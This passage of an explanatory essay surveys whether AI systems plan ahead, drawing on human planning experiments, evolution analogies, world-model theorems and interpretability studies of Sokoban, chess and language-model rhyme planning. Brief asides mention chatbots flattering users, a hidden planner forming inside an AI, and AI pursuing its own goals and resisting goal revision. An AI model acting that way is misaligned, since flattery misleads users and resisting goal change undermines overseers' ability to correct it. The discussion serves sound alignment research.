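However, habit can look like planning in these experiments. An agent may store where its actions lead separately from what those places are worth, which is called a successor representation. In the earlier corridor example, with 10 points at the far end and a discount rate of 0.9, this agent would store that going right leads to the far end, with a discounted weight of 0.656. Multiplying that by 10 points gives the same 6.56 as before. If someone tells the agent that the points have gone, it multiplies by zero and turns left immediately, as a planner would. But it would not account for a new wall across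 the corridor, because its stored record of where the corridor leads would be out of date.

### How much habit and paper carry

People can also combine planning with habit, as many AI systems do, by searching a few steps ahead and then relying on stored estimates of value. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe such models, which reproduce several human patterns, including shallower planning under time pressure and a gradual shift towards habit with training. They also cite evidence that the brain simulates possible events during rest. These simulations could train habits, so people may also do some of their planning before they face a choice.

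Written plans, which the experiments did not study, probably matter more as projects get longer. A builder works out that the roof has to go on before the plaster, writes both down with dates, and from then on mostly looks at the current week's page. She can reach a goal ten months away while rarely thinking more than a few steps ahead, because she wrote down the results of her earlier planning instead of keeping them in her head.

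Human look-ahead therefore seems to be short and highly selective, at least in laboratory problems. This makes people a better example of Soares's persistent pursuer of goals, who plans a little, acts, and plans again, than of the elaborate long-term strategist that Barak and Edelman doubted would do well. But the evidence covers minutes at most, and Kuperwajs and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows whether such findings hold in less controlled settings.

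### Why planning might have evolved

Short-range planning does not require language or culture. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region that represents an animal's position. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, its hippocampal activity represents successive positions along the possible paths ahead, and these sequences correspond closely to the route the rat then takes. In people, similar sequences take 40 to 200 milliseconds per imagined step. People also have a slower process, taking about 800 milliseconds per step, that may be closer to what they experience as thinking ahead.

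Kool and colleagues were not writing about evolution, but their five features suggest when natural selection would favour such an ability. Planning helps most when the options differ a lot, conditions change quickly and actions have reliable effects. A rabbit that always feeds beside its burrow can run home out of habit. But if a fox appears when a fallen tree is blocking the usual path, a rabbit that knows the area could gain a lot from imagining another route before it runs.

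The same reasoning suggests that planning would spread more slowly where habits work well, even if the goal is distant. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn and eats them months later needs only an instinct to hoard. Evolution has therefore produced behavior that serves distant goals both with and without planning. A critic could fairly reply that instinct has never produced anything like a steam engine, so the tasks that matter most may be the ones it can't handle.

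### Whether planning is a social habit

One essayist argued in 2023 that long-term human planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people copy from one another, rather than a general ability. For example, most teenagers who compare universities do so because it is normal at their age, not because they have worked out what would serve their distant goals. The essayist suspected that the same is true of all long-term planning, only less obviously.

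Another example was someone who orders a favourite cake a week in advance. This looks like a plan based on a model of the world. The essayist also liked cake but had never thought of ordering one so early, and concluded that the other person had picked up the habit socially. The week's delay also seems too long for the brain to learn by reward that ordering produced the cake.

On this view, people look goal-directed because such behaviour brought success and status, so others copied it over thousands of years. For example, someone who takes on the role of a startup founder also adopts a story about a distant goal and habits such as working hard and asking for help. If this is right, there may be no simple planning algorithm for AI training to rediscover. The essayist found that reassuring because an AI would then learn planning as a set of visible customs, and a hidden planner would be less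 likely to form inside it.

The evidence for this account is mostly introspection. The board-game experiments count against extending it to short-range planning, since people can't rely on custom to choose moves in a game invented for the study. But the essayist had already made an exception for people's immediate surroundings, so these experiments don't refute the claim about planning over months and years.

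The argument about the cake is weaker. A person can know that orders take a week without having learned it from rewards. But if she uses that fact to choose between ordering today and baking on Saturday, she is comparing the outcomes of two actions, which is planning even if she learned the fact from someone else. Social learning probably explains a lot about which options come to mind.

This overlaps with the dispute between Vendrov and his reader over whether culture or individual search explains human success. Pope roughly estimates that culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as the genome does. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. It also assumes that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives through culture. These figures are guesses, but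 culture would still be much faster if the estimate were 1,000 times too high.

The calculation explains how human abilities could grow so fast while brains changed little, but not where new ideas came from. The experiments suggest that inventors didn't need to plan far ahead, since people who each look only a few steps ahead could still recognise an improvement and keep it. Getting culture started was a separate problem, because early humans gained little from sharing ideas when nobody was listening.

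### Which learning process to compare

Soares's argument from evolution concerns goals as well as abilities. Natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes, but it produced people who pursue food, friendship and knowledge despite all kinds of obstacles. He expects AI training to similarly produce systems that pursue their own goals. These goals need not all be strategic. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the website of his book with Yudkowsky, compares some chatbots' tendency to flatter users to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts.

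Pope rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI training. Natural selection adjusts only the genome, and most of what each brain learns is lost at death, whereas AI training directly adjusts the network that will do the work. Pope therefore thinks people's indifference to spreading their genes is no evidence about whether an AI's goals would stray from its training.

He also disputes the common claim that evolution trained people for one environment and modern life then placed them in another. A child born today learns from modern surroundings from the start, so she is a newly trained system rather than an old one in a new environment. This is a strong objection to using evolution to predict AI goals, but it weakens the case for planning much less, because Pope regards learning within a lifetime as the better comparison, and people who learn this way do plan.

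Byrnes uses a different argument to reach a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He matches the genome to the program that engineers write, as the last column shows.

| In humans | If evolution is like training | If the genome is like code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers' design work |
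| Genome | Parameters that training sets | Program that runs the training |
| Learning during life | Learning while in use | Training |
| An adult's thinking | The trained system at work | The trained system at work |

Byrnes argues that engineers will design the central learning method themselves, as they did the learning methods in use when he wrote. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is extremely complicated but takes little compute to run, so an automatic search can test millions of versions. A learning method is simple to describe but takes a lot of compute to run, so it is better suited to human design.

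Byrnes thinks part of the human brain learns a model of the world and uses it to choose actions with foresight, and that engineers will probably build something similar. His comparison therefore does not suggest that AI will avoid planning. Planning could be part of the design and would not have to emerge unexpectedly during training.

Byrnes's comparison fits language models imperfectly. He stresses that people keep learning while they think, so what someone works out in the first five minutes changes how her brain handles the next five. GPT-3, which he used as a contrast, did not learn in this way while answering a question. A model that writes out its reasoning can build on earlier steps, but it does so by using the text it has already written, without changing its parameters.

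### Shared tasks, shared limits and human text

Even with the right comparison, there must be a reason for an AI to resemble a person. It might face the same tasks, work under the same limits, or have learned from text people wrote. These reasons support quite different predictions.

The strongest argument from humans to AI would rest on the tasks they share. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), the mathematician David Mumford discusses the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that brains and machines facing the same problems, regardless of what they are made of, should share a theory of how to solve them. For comparison, people have independently invented the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, several times because it suits the job so well. If planning suits long, unfamiliar tasks equally well, any system that does them reliably should plan.

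The human case shows that planning is one way to do long tasks, but it can't establish on its own that an AI must plan to do them. Chess programs also search, despite having very different hardware, but engineers usually built the search in. Better evidence would be systems that repeatedly learned to plan during training without being designed to. The tasks would also have to be as unfamiliar to the machine as they are to a person. Even then, the evidence would not show how far ahead a system plans or what its goals are.

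Shared limits would support the prediction that machines, like people, search shallowly and rely heavily on subgoals, for as long as the limits last. More computing power relaxes these limits only slowly. With 30 options at each move, a machine that can examine a million times as many sequences as a person can look only about four moves further ahead, because 30⁴ is already 810,000. Any planner in a complicated world therefore has to be selective, and subgoals should remain useful. But there is no reason to expect a machine to have the human reflex of stopping at a large loss unless something in its training encourages it.

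A language model that learns from human text should be able to produce plans in the style people write them, including timetables, lists of steps and worked solutions, along with some typical human mistakes. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that Maia, a version of AlphaZero trained on human games, captures how people of different strengths play. The two programs share much of their design, but only Maia plays like people. Similarly, a language model's resemblance to people may fade as developers train it more by reward and less by imitation.

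An AI that copies human plans also may not acquire human motives. People imitate others partly because they want something, such as approval, whereas a model trained on text learns to continue it. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes several human assumptions about goals to what it calls "Approval Reward", including the assumption that it is normal and good for a person's goals to change over the years. If this assumption depends on caring what others think, an AI could write human-sounding plans but be less willing than people to revise its goals.

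In a 2026 online discussion, one participant suggested that evolution gave people an instinct for pursuing long-term goals, and that language models lack it. Human writing contains few complete records of someone steering a project through months of small decisions, so a model cannot easily learn this skill from text. This would explain how a system could know a lot about project management and still run a project badly.

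Two online commenters disagreed about how much of this ability evolution could have supplied, though neither offered a measurement. One argued that long before farming, people had to plan months ahead to choose where to live and hunt. The other replied that evolution had given people lasting attitudes and attachments, but that they have had the tools of abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, which leaves little time for natural selection to adapt them to complex projects lasting months.

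Child development suggests that planning comes from both instinct and practice. According to Mumford, children begin to imagine future events at about four or five, but at five they still cannot combine smaller plans into complex ones or prepare alternatives in case something goes wrong. Adult planning develops in adolescence, along with a second spurt in the insulation of the brain's long-distance connections. The timing suggests that some of this development is inherited, but Mumford also attributes a large part of it to experience and mistakes, and estimates that the whole process takes about 20 years. To the extent that the ability comes from practice, developers could train AI to plan by giving it long tasks, without having to reproduce anything that evolution did.

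## Whether general competence requires a world model, and whether that means planning

Practice on long tasks can teach a system to plan only if the system also learns what its actions lead to. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines could do without an internal model of this kind, because the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot that keeps looking at its surroundings does not need to represent them.

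Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must contain a predictive model of its environment if it succeeds often enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. An observer who knows the goals can recover that model from the agent's choices alone. This is the reverse of planning, which derives actions from a goal and a model.

### What the theorem assumes

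The assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. The chance of reaching each next state must also depend only on the current state and the action, and never change. Finally, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other eventually, and have at least two actions. A robot in a building where each door has a fixed chance of sticking would fit these assumptions, but a company in a changing market would not.

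The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences that the agent must complete in order, and into choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Depth does not measure time, since a single sub-goal to reach a state "eventually" may take a thousand steps.

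The agent's failure rate, δ (delta), limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best possible robot would deal with the fault 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. Randomness in the environment does not count against the agent, because it limits the best policy too. The agent has to know how likely each outcome is, but it does not have to predict which one will happen.

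### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to find that number. The robot will make ten pushes, each starting with the door closed. Before it starts, it must press a green button to aim for at most k openings or a red one to aim for more than k. The observer repeats this for different values of k and watches only which button the robot presses.

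| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

A robot that always picks the likelier goal switches to green at k = 7. It would switch there only if the door's probability lay between about 0.64 and 0.74, so the observer now knows the probability to within about a tenth. With 100 pushes, the same method would narrow it to about a hundredth.

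A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose either goal as long as its choice is at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so its switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

Each push adds two sub-goals (making the push and getting the required result) and the button adds one, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of choices like these, not at every goal of that depth.

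### How accurate the model must be

For a result with probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the door, a perfect agent at depth 21 gives an error of at most 0.14. The limit falls to 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.014 at depth 2,001. These limits are looser than the worked example because the formula covers every probability and failure rate. When the failure rate δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

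Depth can also make up for frequent failure. By this formula, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 2,001 must contain as good a model as a perfect agent at depth 201. But the formula permits large relative errors for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the permitted error at depth 21 is 0.03, three times the probability, so an agent could be competent in the theorem's sense without knowing that a rare accident was possible.

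Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model.

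However, these agents were designed to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the recovery method works, but not that an agent would learn a model without being designed to. That claim depends on the theorem's proof.

### Immediate goals and single goals

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents whose goals extend only to the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, an observer can't use its choices to bound any transition probability. Suppose two keys open a lock equally often. Picking either one is optimal whether they work 1% of the time or 99%, so the choice doesn't show how often they work. The agent needs to know only which key is more likely to work, not the actual probability.

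An agent with one distant goal also needs much less than a full model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that maximizes a single reward over time, and an observer who initially thinks all possible environments are equally likely. With n states and m actions, the best policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment. In almost every environment, each state has one best action, and picking it out of five takes about 2.3 bits. With 20 states and five actions, the policy therefore contains about 46 bits of information about the environment, while the full model contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

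The theorem is consistent with the corridor agent described earlier, which pursued a distant reward using stored values and no world model. That agent had only one goal, and the theorem's conclusion depends on the variety of goals as much as on their depth.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random, and few see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

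If the robot randomises, the observer looks at which button it favours. The robot's failure rate must now be below one half, because a robot that always chose by coin toss would have at least half the best chance of success, yet the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, so for the door, with 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, the permitted error rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

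Cifuentes strengthened the theorem in another way, by showing that much simpler goals are enough. "At most seven openings in ten pushes" covers 968 different sequences of results, whereas each of his goals offers a choice between only two, such as several openings in a row or a single failure. Three openings in a row have a 34% chance, a single failure 30%, and four openings in a row 24%, so a competent robot will prefer three openings to a failure, but a failure to four openings. Only a probability of opening between about 0.68 and 0.72 fits both choices, and the deeper of the two goals has a depth of just 9.

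The result for hidden states holds even if the agent sees the same thing everywhere and never knows where it is, because the goals have no deadline. After pressing the right button, the robot can move at random. It will eventually return to the door and push it the required number of times, though it may not notice that it has achieved its goal.

Cifuentes says a penalty for taking too long might make this result false. The result can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world. For a robot that sees the same thing everywhere, the best policy for such a goal does not depend on the transition probabilities, so we could learn nothing about them even from a robot that succeeded perfectly. Since practical goals usually have deadlines, the extension to hidden states supports only a limited conclusion about real-world systems.

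### Uneven competence

The theorem also assumes one failure rate for every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses each action by a fixed rule from the current state and the goal, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small losses multiply over long sequences, as small risks per step do in Barak and Edelman's argument about training on long tasks.

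Despite this, the theorem still holds at any depth the agent can manage. Richens and colleagues also pointed out that, at any fixed failure rate, the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the goals get deeper. But imperfect agents of the kind Lu and colleagues studied cannot maintain a fixed failure rate at unlimited depth.

Lu and colleagues suggest testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door where their test had confirmed that the agent's model was accurate, and a pen and paper where the test had not. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When asked to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. A system can therefore succeed at a long task with a patchy model, provided the model is accurate at the few steps the task depends on.

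A practical drawback of their test is that the tester needs a good estimate of the true probability to confirm that the agent knows it. They also show that where an agent performs badly, its behaviour can fit a false model of the world. An observer then cannot tell whether the agent has a wrong model or uses a good one badly.

### A map of Manhattan

That ambiguity matters for the best-known evidence that good prediction does not require a coherent model. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan to predict the next turn from a start, a destination and the turns so far. They then reconstructed the street map implied by the transformers' routes, adding anything not on the true map only when a route required it.

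The map reconstructed from the transformer's routes was incoherent and included streets running in physically impossible directions. Occasional errors could not explain this. When Vafa and colleagues corrupted routes from the true map at the transformer's error rate, the map reconstructed from them was much closer to the real city.

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), instead tests how a trained network generalises. The test repeatedly fits the network to small artificial datasets that obey a proposed world model, then checks whether the network extrapolates from them as that model would. For instance, if a network trained on planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should tend to follow those laws. Accurately predicting a planet's next position would not be enough to pass.

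*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examined the taxi network by intervening inside it, and found that it does contain a street map and uses it to navigate. A strange reconstruction could mean that the network's map is bad, or that the map is good but the mechanisms that locate the network on it and guide it sometimes fail. The original experiment still shows that the network's routes were inconsistent, but it is much weaker evidence that the network had no coherent map.

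Neither reading conflicts with the theorem. The taxi network learned one kind of task, predicting turns on the way to a destination, and nobody showed that it had a low failure rate across varied multi-step goals. If its map is incoherent, the theorem implies that it would fail at some of those goals. If its map is good but it uses the map badly, the theorem does not apply, because it covers only agents that perform well. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what such an agent knows.

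### Having a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

The door example shows the difference. Suppose training has stored the right button for every k from 0 to 10, red for 0 to 6 and green for 7 to 10. An observer can work out from all eleven choices that the door opens about 70% of the time. The robot only looks up one entry at a time, without using the probability or imagining ten pushes.

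A list like this cannot cover every possible goal, because their number grows extremely fast with depth. An agent that succeeds at goals it never met in training must be working out at least some of its answers, which is the best argument for linking the theorem to planning. But the calculation might be small, since the robot could store a single number for the door and compare it with k/10. It would then be using a model when it acts, and might count as a planner by Carlsmith's loose standard, but it would not be simulating a sequence of events.

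Success at a deep goal is therefore poor evidence of a long planning horizon. In the proof, a goal of depth 2,001 takes one informed choice at the start, followed by 1,000 repetitions of the same routine. The theorem might be more relevant to planning if its goals required a different decision at every stage, each depending on the ones before.

The recovered model also covers only single steps. A system can in principle chain these steps to predict any future, but the errors build up. If the robot's model put the probability of the door opening at 0.65 instead of 0.7, it would give ten openings in a row a 1.3% chance, when the true chance is 2.8%. A system with a fairly good one-step model may still have good reason to plan only a few steps ahead, as Jiang and colleagues found for planners with little data.

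The theorem is still evidence against reaching broad competence without learning how the world works. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If such a model can't be learned, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long, varied tasks in that environment, which gives some support to Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term strategy. But an accurate model contains the information a planner needs to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, so a broadly competent system that does not plan may lack only a procedure for using what it already knows.

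A system may also learn a world model without first becoming a competent agent. Zhu notes that the text used to train language models describes many actions and their consequences. Predicting the next word can therefore teach a language model both what people do and what happens when they do it.

As in the corridor, we can test whether an agent consults a model by changing the world and telling the agent about the change. If a robot is told that an oiled door now opens 95% of the time, and it uses that number, it should press red for every k up to 9. This would show that the robot uses its model, but not how far ahead it looks.

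## Whether trained networks look ahead inside

Researchers study how far ahead a network looks by examining its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process an input. They have found plans that reach dozens of moves ahead in a small network that plays a puzzle game, and mostly a few words ahead in language models. How to interpret these results depends a lot on the kind of test that produced them.

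### Reading a plan and changing it

The simplest test is probing. Researchers record a network's activations in many situations, note what the network did later, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict that behaviour from the activations. If the probe predicts much better than one trained only on the original input, the activations contain information about what the network will do.

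However, the network may not use that information. Some behaviour is also predictable without any plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

Researchers can test whether an apparent plan inside a network affects its behaviour by changing the activations that seem to represent it. In patching, they copy activations from one input into the network while it processes another. In steering, they add a pattern of numbers that stands for a different plan. In ablation, they set activations to zero. If the behaviour changes to match the new plan, the altered activations influence what the network does. Random changes can also disturb a network, so a good experiment compares their effects with those of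 the targeted change.

Interventions can provide evidence that a network uses a representation, which probing alone cannot. But Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?* that even a successful intervention leaves some doubt, because the representation might affect the output only when researchers insert it artificially.

### Fifty moves ahead in Sokoban

Much of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

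In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes, without giving it a model of the game. The network's internal memory is a grid that matches the board, and it runs three layers three times before every move. It solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. With up to seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, giving it more computation on the same position, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

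A system that plans should do all this, but a system with a rich enough set of habits might too. So Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They counted a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the next box to leave it would go, or that no box would leave it again. Other probes predicted the player's own path. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to work out much by itself, but the probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the network had five extra steps of computation.

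Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% with random patterns. Redirecting a box worked less often, 56% to 81% of the time, but random patterns worked at most 32% of the time.

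In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues measured how far ahead such plans reach. In a network with only 1.29 million parameters, their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Altering the plan changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The success rate rose to 82% when they counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, excluding pushes into an obvious dead end.

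Their probe for the player's own steps shows why the second kind of test matters. It predicted those steps fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a standard measure, but altering them changed the player's action only 7% of the time. A later study suggests this is partly because the network uses its plan for the player's path only when the player is not pushing a box.

The network also sometimes gained time to plan by walking in circles before an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster during those circles than at other times. Even so, in some levels it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest. It avoided this mistake when the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a worse plan on it and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better one and followed it.

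### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure the network uses. The network keeps several maps of the board for each direction. A high value on a "right" map means a box on that square will go right. The network starts short paths at the boxes and the targets, then lengthens them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

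If a path runs right from a box and reaches a wall, the network puts a negative value at the wall. That value spreads back along the path and cancels its last few steps, so the network can extend a different path from an earlier square. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information carried over from earlier steps in the 59 channels that store these maps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the connections that lengthen paths 1.4 times as strong.

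Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the plan with the highest value. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense. It also does not clearly meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. But the network works out where pushes lead and drops the ones that lead nowhere, so it plans in the ordinary sense.

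### Later moves in a chess network

The Sokoban network can run its layers again and carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next. Garfinkel doubted that a network without such loops could plan at all. The chess program Leela Chess Zero can be used to test this, because its network chooses a move in a single pass. The full program then runs a separate search that uses the network's suggestions.

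In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. They chose puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves, then patched the activations for individual squares. Patching the squares of certain future moves had a much larger effect on the network's choice of first move than patching most other squares. For example, if the best line was a knight sacrifice, a forced reply and a rook move to the edge of the board, patching the square where the rook would land could change the network's first move.

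Jenner and colleagues conclude that the network looks ahead in some positions, which is more than Garfinkel expected from this kind of design. This result is weaker evidence that training leads to planning on its own, because programs of this kind train their network to predict the moves their search selects. The network is also much larger than the Sokoban one, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

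Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the same tests to what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. This is a small-scale case of Carlsmith's distinction between being able to plan and acting on a plan.

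### Accountants and rabbits

A language model's actions are the words it writes. The best-known evidence of latent planning, which happens in a model's activations rather than in its written output, comes from a 2025 study of rhyme by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote this line. When the researchers altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

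Hanna and Ameisen built their definition of latent planning on that result. It requires a representation of a later word to cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier text that prepares for the word, which they call backward planning. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". That would not be backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called.

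One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model must determine the noun before it can choose correctly between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it belonged, doing so in over 80% of cases. In another task, the smaller models could work out that one dog remained after four of five had left, but still write "there are 1 dog".

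The models had internal features that represented the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at writing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying them by five often corrected the mistake, while boosting random features did not help. The intervention also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models already had the beginnings of the mechanism.

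Writing couplets requires looking further ahead, because the rhyme may be eight or more words away. Given 985 first lines, the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen then turned down the features for the original rhyme sound and turned up those for another. The model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it was planning ahead.

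To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines the model had written while steered towards the new rhyme. If the model had built those lines towards that rhyme, they should have led to it more easily than lines written for the old one. But the model, still steered, reached the new rhyme about equally often from either kind of line. It seemed to write most of the line with little regard to the ending, and then find a rhyme when it got there.

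Larger models sometimes prepared for a specific word over a short phrase, such as "in the night". This was rare but became more common with size. Hanna and Ameisen also found that a model could use one mechanism to plan for "an accountant" and another to handle couplets. They describe these abilities as piecemeal.

### A rhyme that only one model uses

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found that a probe can detect much more information in a model than the model uses. They examined the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the Anthropic study had found a planned rhyme in Claude. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the next word.

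They then patched activations at the same place. For instance, they took activations from a run whose first line ended in "fear" and put them into a run whose first line ended in "fright". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once, from 100 attempts per model and position.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
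|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Five of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, moved most of this information there. The other models continued to use the rhyme word itself. In those models, the line break may have contained the rhyme only because it attended to the previous word.

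A poet starting a new page could copy the rhyme to the top or turn back to the old page when she needs it. Gemma-3-27B does something like the first, and the other models do something like the second. Size does not explain this difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. Neither method shows that a model composes the line to lead up to its last word. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their test concerns Hanna and Ameisen's first condition and not the second.

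### A short view within long reasoning

A couplet ends after a dozen words, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations at the start of its reasoning already contain the course that reasoning will take. They applied a probing method called Tele-Lens to two models on 12 tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to general knowledge. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

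In one task, the model had to determine whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It counted through the sequence in writing. After each step, the probe predicted the final answer from the smaller model's activations.

| Progress | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|
| three digits left | 49% |
| two digits left | 51% |
| one digit left | 51% |
| all digits counted | 97% |

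Even with one digit left, when the model needed to look only one step further to have the answer, the probe did no better than chance. Other measures also suggested a short horizon. The right token was among the probe's five candidates more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. The probe could seldom predict how long the reasoning would be, though it did better where that length followed the length of the question.

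On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few words of reasoning. But these predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough first impression rather than the result of a hidden plan.

These experiments relied on probing alone, and a probe that fails may have missed information stored in another form. More importantly, someone can plan a calculation without knowing its answer. A person adding up a restaurant bill plans to go through it from top to bottom and then add the tip, but she doesn't know the total until the end. The counting task could involve this kind of plan, and a test for the final answer would not detect it.

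### Horizons that follow the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that the horizon depends on what a model has to do. They trained small models on two artificial tasks and measured how much the computation before the first output had in common with the model's state at each later output. Their measure was mutual information, which for two quantities A and B is

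I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and B each take two equally likely values and always match, knowing one tells you the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they are unrelated, it is zero. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first compressed the activations into a limited set of codes, so their figures are meaningful only relative to one another.

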